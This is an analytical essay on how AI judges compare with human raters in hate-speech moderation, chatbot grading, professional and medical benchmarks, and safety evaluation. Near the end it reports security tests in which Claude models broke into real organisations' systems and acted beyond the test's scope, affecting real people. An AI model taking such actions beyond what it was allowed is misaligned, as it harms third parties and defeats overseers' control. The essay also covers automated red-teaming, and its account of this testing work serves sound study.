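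Some experts were more open to using AI to monitor posts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook's Problems?* (2018) that what Zuckerberg described was possible. He could not say whether Facebook would reach the necessary accuracy, because it had not published its methods or results. Florian Schaub of the University of Michigan thought Facebook would have to rely on AI because it could never hire enough people to monitor every post.

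### Why word lists and early classifiers failed

A keyword filter flags any post that contains a word on a list. It wrongly flags people who quote an insult to condemn it (counter-speech), for example, or members of a minority who use a slur for their own group in a friendly or defiant way (a reclaimed slur). It also misses threats that contain no offensive word, such as "Someone should visit that family tonight". Anyone who works out which words are on the list can evade the filter by misspelling them or inventing codes for them.

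Early classifiers learned from posts that people had already labelled. The simplest kind gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The posts "Your family are vermin" and "He said my family are vermin" both get most of their score from "vermin", although the first is an attack and the second reports one. Classifiers that take account of word order do better on this pair, but they still cannot use information they aren't given, such as who wrote the post, who it was for and what the other person had just said. Without that information, "Lovely to see you people here again" could be a welcome or a taunt.

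Slang causes a different problem. When a harmless word becomes a code for an ethnic group, a classifier keeps treating it as harmless until people label enough new examples and retrain it. Many languages had few labelled examples to begin with. At the 2018 hearing, Senator Patrick Leahy showed Zuckerberg Facebook posts from Myanmar that called for the murder of Muslim journalists. Facebook's detection systems had not caught them, and civil society groups had to help get them removed. Zuckerberg answered that the company was hiring more people who could read Burmese.

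Large language models avoid some of these problems. Their training data usually includes a good deal of slang, quotation and irony, and a company can give them its full policy and the rest of the conversation along with the post. But if the meaning depends on something outside the text, such as whether the writer belongs to the group in question, a model's answer is a guess, as a human moderator's would be.

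### Tests on hateful and abusive comments

By June 2024, language models were close to human raters at detecting harmful content. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), a model working alone reached between 90.1% and 98.2% of the accuracy of human raters. The researchers took the correct answers from human raters, so the model was marked wrong whenever it disagreed with a mistaken human label.

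The model's answers differed from the human labels on 5,896 comments, or 7.4% of the total. The researchers used a further rating to break the ties. For hate speech, this rating matched the model's answer 49% of the time and the original label 43% of the time, while 8% of cases lacked the context to decide. For election misinformation, it matched the original label 52% of the time and the model's answer 43% of the time.

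The model was right slightly more often than the labels on the hate speech comments where they differed, and they agreed on all the others, so the model is slightly more accurate overall on hate speech. If it also differed from 7.4% of the hate speech labels, its lead is only about 0.4 percentage points, and I would treat the two as equally accurate.

Errors in the labels also limited how the researchers could use the model. One of their designs let it act on clear violations without human review, provided it was almost never wrong. But they could not get its precision (the share of flagged comments that actually broke the rules) above 99% for hate speech or harassment. They thought this was probably because people had labelled some hateful comments as acceptable.

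The AltRA-Test, which replaces one of three human raters with a model, gave less clear results. Omar and colleagues used it on two relevant collections. Measuring Hate Speech contains social media comments that people rate for severity, and ConvAbuse contains chatbot conversations in which people rate how abusive the user is. The table shows estimates of how well four models using the default prompt agreed with a typical person. The estimates again assume that models and people use each label about equally often.

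| | Measuring Hate Speech | ConvAbuse |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.20 | 0.69 |

None of the eleven text models passed on Measuring Hate Speech with that prompt. On ConvAbuse, when each model used its best prompt, only Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna passed, all narrowly.

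The failure on hate speech was also narrow, at least for the best models. With the default margin, a mixed panel needed agreement above about 0.483. Gemini 3.1 Pro's panel averaged 0.50 with the default prompt and 0.51 with worked examples. The default-prompt result still failed because the test's random draws vary a lot with only 300 comments. A larger sample might well have produced a pass. So nobody has shown that the models match these raters, but the result is only weak evidence that people are better.

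Omar and colleagues do not explain why the two collections gave different results, but one likely reason is the material. The target of abuse is often obvious in a conversation with a chatbot, whereas a social media comment may refer to an argument that neither the model nor the rater has access to. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did nearly as well as people on ConvAbuse and very badly on hate speech, which suggests that ConvAbuse is easier.

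The two datasets also differed in their number of raters. Measuring Hate Speech had 7,912, who each rated about six of the comments in the test. ConvAbuse, judging by its results, had only about eight regular raters, who each handled many conversations. A group that small can settle on a common standard, and a model has a better chance of learning one standard than thousands.

### Whose judgment the machine has to match

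Suppose ten people rate a joke in which the writer uses a slur for their own group. The nine raters from outside the group call it hateful, and the one rater from the group does not. Two raters chosen at random will agree 80% of the time, because 36 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two outsiders. A model that calls the joke hateful will agree with nine of the ten raters, or 90%. By this measure, the model looks better than a typical person because it agrees with the outsiders rather than with the one rater who probably understood the joke.

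Omar and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters, each with its own correct answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes even when it made somewhat more random errors than the human raters. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool, even if it made fewer random errors than the human raters.

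Real raters probably do differ in this way. Omar and colleagues cite *Annotators with Attitudes*, a 2022 paper by Maarten Sap and others, which linked raters' beliefs and identities to what they call toxic. Omar and colleagues also checked for differences in DICES-350, a collection of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. They divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race, and ran the test separately in each.

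Four models passed with all 123 people in one pool. Only one of them, the small Gemma 3 12B, also passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx raters and in two other groups.

I would not read too much into these failures. All of them were narrow, and with four models and 13 groups there were 52 chances to fail. The fact that three models failed in the same group is more suggestive, but all three were compared with the same 22 people, so an unusual set of raters would have affected them all. The Latinx raters also agreed with one another more than any other group did (0.25), which made the test slightly harder for the models to pass.

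The same data also suggest that two people of the same race or age disagree about the safety of a chatbot's answer nearly as much as any two people in the study. Agreement was 0.20 among all 123 people and ranged from 0.14 to 0.25 within the groups. If background accounted for most of the disagreement, agreement within the groups would be much higher.

Some disagreement is only about strictness. Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, separates this from the rest by estimating the severity of each comment and the threshold of each rater at the same time. In its simplest form, if p is the probability that a rater calls a comment hateful, then

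log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = severity of the comment − rater's threshold

For a comment with a severity of 1, a strict rater with a threshold of 0 will call it hateful 73% of the time, and a lenient rater with a threshold of 2 will do so 27% of the time. The two raters may still rank all comments in the same order. A company can correct for this kind of difference by choosing how strict to be, but that doesn't help when raters disagree about which of two comments is worse.

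*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this method to language models, using the Measuring Hate Speech comments. It warns that models may not transfer well to sensitive work like this even when their benchmark accuracy is high, and that replacing human moderators could have unintended consequences for particular identity groups.

"Matching people" on hate speech therefore means matching the people someone happened to recruit. A platform that wants to know whether its model treats a minority's speech fairly has to recruit enough raters from that minority and record who they are. Seven of the 20 collections that Omar and colleagues used don't allow this check, because they include no information about the raters. Picking raters who gave varied answers doesn't solve the problem either, since a minority view and a careless mistake look the same in the data.

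### How Meta changed its moderation

Platforms began automating moderation before programs could match their human moderators. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) recall that many platforms were rapidly adopting automated moderation in spring 2020, a month into the pandemic. Their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued at the time that the change should be temporary.

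These systems made a lot of mistakes. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts and other items a day, not counting its action against large spam attacks. Meta later estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been wrong. It then halved its mistakes in the United States within a few months, partly by switching off the automated systems with the worst records and partly by requiring more confidence before removing anything.

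Requiring more confidence before removing a post is an easy way to reduce wrongful removals, but it usually leaves more bad posts up. Meta reported that bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly over the same period, and attributed the rise to a spike in sharing in March. A fall in mistakes is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also reports how many violations it caught.

Meta made its first strong claim about language models in the same report, from May 2025, writing that they were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". It did not name the areas. Meta was also using the models to take posts out of its review queues when the models were highly confident that a post broke no rule. These posts stayed up without a moderator looking at them.

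In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). Until then it had paid companies like Accenture for much of the manual review, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). According to Meta's early results, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation in tests as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports about impersonation of the most imitated celebrities by more than 80%.

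None of those figures is about hate speech. Whether an account belongs to a celebrity is a question of fact, and software can check login locations and web addresses that a moderator might overlook. Success at this does not show that the same systems can recognise parody or a reclaimed slur.

heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that, by June 2026, language models had taken over about half of the requests that Meta used to send to human reviewers. Meta planned to raise the share to around nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. This could save billions of dollars a year, though Meta says its reason is quality. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta's evidence is that its models made 13% fewer errors than people in tests and found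 10% more real violations.

TikTok has also moved towards automated moderation. When it announced cuts to its moderation team in London in August 2025, it said that automation took down more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. That figure measures how much of the removal work machines do, but not how often they are right. Meta's figures at least compare machines with people.

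### Meta's 13% and its employees' complaints

In November 2026 Meta employees gave the Guardian a very different account, which Harrison Dupré (2026) relays in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Users find it harder to get such mistakes fixed because some of the teams that would have helped have shrunk by a third or a half. Meta replied with the same two figures, 13% and 10%, and said that people can appeal.

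Both sides could be right. Suppose that 90% of the posts in Meta's tests are in English and that human reviewers get 10 in every 100 wrong in every language. If the models get 8 in 100 wrong in English and 15 in 100 wrong in other languages, they make 8.7 mistakes per 100 posts overall, 13% fewer than people, but 50% more than people in languages other than English. I made up these numbers, but nothing Meta has published rules them out. Meta has said that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the earlier ones covered about 80 languages, but these figures don't measure how accurate the systems are in each language.

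The employees' evidence also has limits. They see the errors but have no reason to count the correct decisions, and many have watched colleagues lose their jobs. The number of wrongful removals could also rise while the error rate falls, because the models process more posts.

It is unclear which model the 13% describes. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, and by June it had told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. A test of one model is poor evidence about another, yet in November Meta repeated the figures it had given in June.

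In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. This is sensible, but it leaves unclear whether "fewer mistakes than humans" means fewer than these reviewers or fewer than contractors working quickly through a queue. To check the claim, outsiders would need to know who the human reviewers were, how often they agreed with one another and who decided which answers were correct. They would also need to know how many posts were tested and how "mistake" was defined, including whether missed violations counted, and to see separate results for each language and type of violation. A random sample of real decisions that independent raters could relabel would help most.

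### Separate dates for matching and adoption

The earliest defensible date for a model matching human raters on hate speech is June 2024, when the tie-breaking ratings in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* slightly favoured the model over the original human labels. That is a little over six years after Grimmelmann called AI "way short of human capabilities". For abuse of chatbots, the date is November 2026, based on the AltRA-Test. Meta's claim of May 2025 can't be used to date either, because it doesn't specify a policy area or a test.

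Automated systems were deciding many real cases by spring 2020 at the latest, about four years before the earliest matching date. Meta's own estimate of its error rate suggests that they were not very good at it. Language models were clearing some posts without human review by May 2025 and handling about half of review requests a year later.

Zuckerberg predicted that tools that could handle some nuance and flag posts more accurately would arrive between 2023 and 2028, and they arrived early in that period. The platform representatives who told Caplan in 2018 that AI could not be trusted with removals were right about the technology of the time, but their industry began trusting it with many removals about two years later.

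### What Meta still leaves to people

Meta's staff still write the rules, design and train the models, and measure their performance. They also make the final decision when a user appeals against the loss of an account, and they handle reports to the police. Meta says that people will also make the "most complex, high-impact decisions", a vague phrase that could cover almost any decision.

These jobs are left to humans for different reasons. Deciding what the rules should be is not a rating task, so no agreement figure could show that a machine should take it over. (WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reports that Meta plans to automate much of a separate task, assessing the risks of new product features.) Humans handle account appeals and police reports mainly so that someone is answerable for the decision. A wrong decision can deprive someone of a livelihood or send police to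 their home, and in some places the law gives users a right to human review.

Meta promises human review only for appeals against disabled accounts. Users can also appeal the removal of a single post, but Meta does not say that a person will decide those appeals, where most arguments about context and parody are likely to come up.

Measuring performance may be the hardest of these jobs to give up. According to heise online, Meta's models were trained partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals. Slang keeps changing, so Meta will need fresh decisions to train new models and to check whether the current ones still work. If models take over nine in ten reviews, far fewer of those decisions will come from people, and a model trained on another model's decisions will also learn that model's mistakes.

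## Grading open-ended answers and professional work

Unlike a moderator, who has a written rule to apply to each post, someone who rates a chatbot's reply often has no rule, and two good replies to the same message may have nothing in common. In the mid-2010s, researchers nevertheless scored conversation programs with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a program's reply shares with a reply written by a person. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested whether those scores reflected the quality of the replies.

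In one example, someone suggests going to see a movie. A person declines and asks for something more active, while a program agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but the program's reply gets a BLEU score of zero.

On everyday conversations from Twitter, the best metric was a version of BLEU that compares only single words and pairs of words. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.12 for ROUGE, but removing punctuation and very common words lowered it to 0.20. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric had a correlation with people's ratings that was reliably above zero. By contrast, when the researchers split the human raters into two random groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95.

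The paper called for a better metric, so it did not claim that only people could ever rate open conversation. At the time, though, people were the only credible raters.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Seven years later, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) still called human evaluation "the gold standard for assessing human preferences", but they also tested GPT-4 as a replacement. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up. One asks for a travel post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six chatbots answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and chose the better one in each.

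GPT-4 agreed with student raters 85% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures count only cases in which both raters picked a winner, which leaves out about a third of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the students 66% of the time and the students agreed with one another 63% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. On the follow-up questions, the figures were 66% and 67%. GPT-4 agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with one another, but the figures over 80% make the task sound easier than it was.

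Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots being compared, from about 70% when they were similarly good to nearly 100% when one was much better. One of the six chatbots, LLaMA-13B, had no training as an assistant, so some of the choices were easy.

June 2023 is a reasonable date for when models matched human judges if the standard is average agreement with graduate students. It doesn't hold under the stricter alternative annotator test, because none of the six models Calderon and colleagues tested on MT-Bench passed. Developers who want to know what people prefer also still need to collect new human choices from time to time.

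People who disagreed with GPT-4 were then shown its verdict. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The verdicts may have included things they had missed, or may only have been persuasive.

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly as chatbots are added. Six chatbots make 15 pairs for every question, and 50 make 1,225. A judge can instead score each answer separately, as G-Eval does with summaries. With ties excluded, GPT-4's separate scores agreed with people as well as its direct comparisons did. But separate scoring produced more ties, and with ties included it agreed with people 60% of the time, compared with 66% for direct comparisons.

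### Order, length and a model's own style

Zheng and colleagues also measured several kinds of judging error. To test the effect of order, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured whichever came second in 5%. An early Claude model favoured whichever came first in 75% of cases. The test was hard because the two answers were often nearly equal. The usual remedy is to get a verdict in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

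To test whether model judges favor longer answers, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a list and put a reworded copy of the list in front, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded answer in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. The evidence that models favor their own answers was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but the researchers thought they had too little data to call this a bias.

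A model acting as a judge can also repeat the mistake in an answer it is grading. GPT-4 accepted incorrect solutions to mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials, although it could solve at least some of those problems when asked directly. When it first wrote its own solution and then graded the answers with that solution beside them, it accepted incorrect solutions in 3 of 20 trials.

Those models are long out of date, but some of the problems remain. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that leading LLM judges had inconsistent preferences in roughly a quarter of difficult cases. For example, a judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A.

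Narrower questions seem to help a great deal. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 checked answers against short criteria that each covered one point. It gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of items. That is good evidence of consistency but not of accuracy, because a judge can repeat a mistake.

The grading scale also affects how closely models' scores match people's. Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The models' average scores were closest to the people's on the 0 to 5 scale and furthest from them on the 0 to 10 scale. Scores within each group were highly consistent on all three scales, so a developer who checked only whether several models agreed would not have noticed that their scores differed from people's.

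### Twenty tasks at once

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets and more than 70,000 items that extends beyond chatbot answers, and tested 11 models on it. The results in their 2025 revision varied widely by task. GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.84 when judging which of two answers better followed an instruction, but 0.01 when judging the safety of medical answers. Its ratings of recipe quality had a correlation of 0.78 with the average human rating, higher than a typical person's 0.65.

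The models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, whereas experts apply stricter criteria. The models also agreed with people more on human writing than on machine writing, which is a drawback because machine writing is what developers most want to grade.

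Toxicity and safety were among the areas where models agreed least with people. Refusals were part of the reason, because the researchers substituted a random label when a model would not give a usable answer, which pulls agreement towards zero. But random labels can't explain GPT-4o's score of about −0.2 on the DICES collections of chatbot conversations, which means it disagreed with people more than guessing would.

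Newer models have changed that result. Four models passed the AltRA-Test on DICES-350 in November 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it on SummEval, where GPT-4o had a correlation of only 0.35 in JUDGE-BENCH. But the same models failed on other datasets, so the advice to validate a judge separately for each task still looks right.

Having a correct answer to compare with makes a large difference in grading. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) gave people and models a question, a response and the correct answer, and asked how well the response matched. Agreement between people was 0.80 after correction for chance, and 27 of the 54 models did about as well or better. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, scored highest, narrowly ahead of GPT-4.5.

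A judge that isn't given the correct answer has to work it out. *JudgeBench* (2024), a different benchmark with a similar name, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on hard problems. A GPT-4o judge with a carefully designed prompt was right on 56.6% of the pairs, not much better than guessing. Models that can now solve such problems should judge them much better, but a judge can still be weak on work it couldn't have done itself.

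### Rubrics written by doctors

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, tries to give the judge most of what it needs to grade an answer through physician-written rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations.

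Suppose someone writes that their father has sudden chest pain and is sweating. A rubric might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for telling them not to drive him to hospital, and subtract 8 for suggesting they wait until morning. A reply that only tells them to call an ambulance gets 10 points out of 15. The judge only has to decide whether the reply meets each criterion, not how good it is overall.

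Applying a rubric can still take judgment. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the examples "does not overstate certainty" and "appropriately recommends urgent care", which a grader has to interpret. In HealthBench, the grader is GPT-4.1. Physicians set the standard and graded some answers to check GPT-4.1's grading, but no physician has to read an answer before it gets a score.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the check, which contains 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, usually two for each case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, their agreement after correction for chance was a little under 0.4.

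On 34 HealthBench criteria that apply to many conversations, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with both figures ranging from 55% to 75%. So a model matched physicians at applying these criteria in 2025, although agreement among the physicians was low. The check covered only a small part of the benchmark. HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria in total, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, and most of the others are specific to one case.

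The particular case accounted for 81.8% of the variation in grades, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and differences between physicians for 2.4%, so the disagreement was not mainly due to some physicians grading more strictly than others. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation left out relevant information, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written cases might therefore reduce disagreement a little, but missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

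Borgohain and Mariathas write that judging health answers "requires expert human judgment", and soon afterwards report that GPT-4.1 judged them as consistently as physicians did. Both statements can be true if the first is about who sets the criteria. Physicians had written the criteria that GPT-4.1 applied, so it didn't have to decide what a good answer should contain.

The Decoder reported that GPT-4.1 graded a test on which it outscored physicians, which is also a possible conflict of interest. Grading against fixed criteria carries less risk that a model will favour its own style than choosing between two answers does, but it doesn't remove that risk.

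HealthBench's successors have kept its division of labour but changed some details. The Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, uses conversations written by physicians and several levels of physician scoring. *InclusionMed* (2026) adds that HealthBench Professional has 525 cases and adjusts scores for answer length, so padding was evidently still a concern. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, uses two judges, GPT-5.1 and a small model whose judging was supervised by physicians. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 criteria, and an answer that covers too few of them gets no credit.

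### Work from 44 occupations

OpenAI was more cautious about professional work in general. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a legal document or an engineering design. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a person's, without being told which was which. (They could sometimes guess. Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.)

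Comparing work this way is slow. A professional took 109 minutes on average to assess one piece, at a cost of about $86, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

The gap between the grader and the experts is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. This is because a tie counts as half an agreement with a win or a loss. The experts scored 20.8 points above 50% and the grader 15.7, so the grader's margin over always calling a tie was at most about three quarters of the experts'. The grader also agreed with the experts less about the work of OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models favour their own answers. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks,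 for example because they needed internet access or a programming language other than Python.

OpenAI used human graders for the main results and wrote that it did not consider the automated grader "a full substitute" for experts. That was accurate in October 2025.

The experts were not especially reliable either. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated the model's work as better about 23% of the time. In about 3% of ratings, they called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. An agreement figure penalizes a grader equally for missing a catastrophic failure and for preferring the plainer of two slide decks.

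### Results from 2026

Several later benchmarks compared an automated judge with experts on similar work. In *MKA* (2026), three experts and an automated rater decided whether work products met each criterion in a rubric. *ClawTrack* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and three professionals score the individual steps AI agents took while doing a job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) made this comparison on answers to business-school cases, and *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) made it on conversations that tested project management and conflict resolution. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) had models mark 1,200 exam answers.

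| What they judged | Measure | Experts with one another | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work products, by criterion | Same verdict | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Steps taken by AI agents | Chance-corrected agreement | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Business cases | Scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |
| Workplace conversations | Chance-corrected agreement | 0.45 to 0.64 | Similar |
| Linux exam answers | Consistency of scores | 0.95 | Lower for every model |

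The first row shows how a percentage can make a judge look better than it is. *MKA* describes its rater as reaching 96.4% of the human ceiling, but the rater disagreed with experts on 3.8% of verdicts, about 19 times the 0.2% on which experts disagreed with one another. Some of its errors look fixable, such as failing work that used different but equivalent wording and judging interactive products by reading the code without running them.

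The *ClawTrack* result is closer, but it compares Claude with the professionals' average score, which is easier to match than one person's. It also rests on only 50 steps, each scored on four qualities. The workplace conversations are the clearest case of a model matching experts. The experts themselves reached no more than moderate agreement on that task, even after repeated training. For the Linux exam, a detailed rubric improved every model's grading, and agreement was highest on the easiest questions.

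On the business cases, the judge scored an average of 6.4 points higher than people did, which is easy to correct. Experts also reviewed the judge's scores after grading on their own. They called 96% of its scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, though only 40% were within ten points of their own. An institution that has staff approve a machine's grading should therefore expect them to approve nearly all the grades, including some they would have contradicted if they had graded first.

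These results show that judges with written criteria came close to experts in 2026 and sometimes matched them. They don't support a single date when judges matched experts on "professional work", because whether they do still depends on the job and the rubric.

### Proofs that a program can check

Developers can also use an ordinary program instead of a judge to check some points. *InclusionMed* describes a medical test with 670 checkpoints, some of which a program grades by checking whether the patient's record ended up in the right state. Mathematicians have taken checking by program much further.

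A referee for a mathematics journal traditionally reads a proof and decides whether each step follows from the last. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, the author spells out the statement and every step of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on whether anyone trusts them. Nobody needs to measure how often Lean agrees with referees, either. If the kernel rejects a step that a referee accepted, it makes sense to look for a gap in the proof.

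Referees can miss errors in published proofs, as a recent example from mathematics shows. Mathematicians use structures called groups to describe symmetry. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The proof that the known list of finite simple groups is complete runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

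The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a faulty definition of "prime" included every odd number, the formal statement would be easy to prove, since 4 is 1 + 3, 6 is 1 + 5 and so on. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but it would not be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

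The same risk applies to the simple groups. The list consists of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, and each needs a formal definition. If one definition were too broad, the theorem could pass every check and still prove less than it appears to. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, and confirm that the proof uses only accepted axioms. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and this is far less reading than 15,000 pages. Mathematicians can also test a definition by proving familiar facts from it, such as that 9 is not prime, and an AI system can help look for mismatches.

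## Who evaluates the safety of AI systems now

Lean's kernel can settle whether a proof follows from its axioms. No program can settle in that way whether an AI system is safe, so developers, government institutes and outside groups piece together an answer from several quite different jobs. "Safety evaluation needs human judgment" may be true of one job and false of another. Eight safety-evaluation roles cover most of the work:

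- grading single answers for harm
- writing test prompts that provoke bad behaviour
- auditing a model's behaviour over long conversations
- reviewing the records of AI agents at work
- grading answers that need expert knowledge of biology or chemistry
- running trials of whether a model helps people do dangerous things
- writing and reviewing risk reports
- deciding whether to release a model

In late 2026, machines do much of the work near the top of this list and very little near the bottom. The evidence that they do it as well as people is patchy even near the top.

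### Grading answers for harm

A developer measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers by sending it thousands of requests and labeling the replies. The usual argument for human labels is that no better standard exists. Omar and colleagues write that "human judgment defines the correct label" where a task has no independent answer key.

That standard works well enough when the rule is clear. By June 2024 a model had reached at least 90% of human accuracy at spotting comments that broke written rules. The standard works much less well for the chatbot conversations in DICES-350, where the raters' chance-corrected agreement about safety was 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using their AltRA-Test.

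The table shows how much a three-rater panel agrees on DICES-350 and on Persuasion, a collection of persuasiveness ratings, depending on who or what supplies the third label. The models used the default prompt. The last row is an estimate for labels drawn at random in the proportions that people use them.

| Source of the third label | DICES-350 | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.20 | 0.31 |
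| Best model | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Level a model has to beat | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Random labels | 0.07 | 0.10 |

On DICES-350, the best model was the small Gemma 3 12B. Its agreement with a typical person works out at about 0.23, compared with 0.14 for Terra, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.20 between two people. All three models passed with their best prompts, but the test allows a model to lower agreement by up to 0.08 here. With the default-prompt figures, Terra would lower it by half of that amount and Gemini by three quarters. I would not conclude that Gemma is the best judge of safety, because people agree so little here that agreeing with them is weak evidence of good judgment.

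A developer can avoid part of this problem by asking whether a reply breaks a particular written policy. People agree on that more easily than on whether the reply is "safe", just as graders of professional work agreed more when they had detailed criteria. But someone still has to write the policy, and the low agreement on DICES-350 suggests that many people would object to whatever it says.

No model passed on Persuasion. Gemini's labels lowered agreement more than random labels would have, and two small models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 4B, did best. The stronger models may have used the rating scale differently from people. Giving a model worked examples can sometimes fix this.

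Persuasion matters for safety because a model that is very good at changing minds could manipulate people. Even a perfect match with these raters would not establish whether a text persuades its readers, because the raters are only guessing at its effect on them. Measuring readers' opinions before and after they see the text would test that effect directly, and it needs people for the same reason that a test of synthetic voices needs listeners.

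### Writing the tests

Developers used to rely on people to write prompts that might provoke bad behaviour. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write the prompts and a classifier check a large chatbot's replies, and found tens of thousands that were offensive.

A machine that writes test prompts should be judged by whether they provoke the behaviour, not by how well it agrees with people. Anyone can check this by reading the replies. A machine that writes a million prompts can therefore be useful even if most of them are poor. However, nobody can count the failures that neither people nor machines have looked for.

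People also still decide what to test and what the model can access during the test, and mistakes about access can do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

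The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar incident with Claude Mythos 5, although AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

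### Auditing behaviour over long conversations

Some bad behaviour appears only after many turns, or only when a model has tools and a reason to misuse them. A person can spend most of a day setting up and playing through one such scenario. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, automates most of this work.

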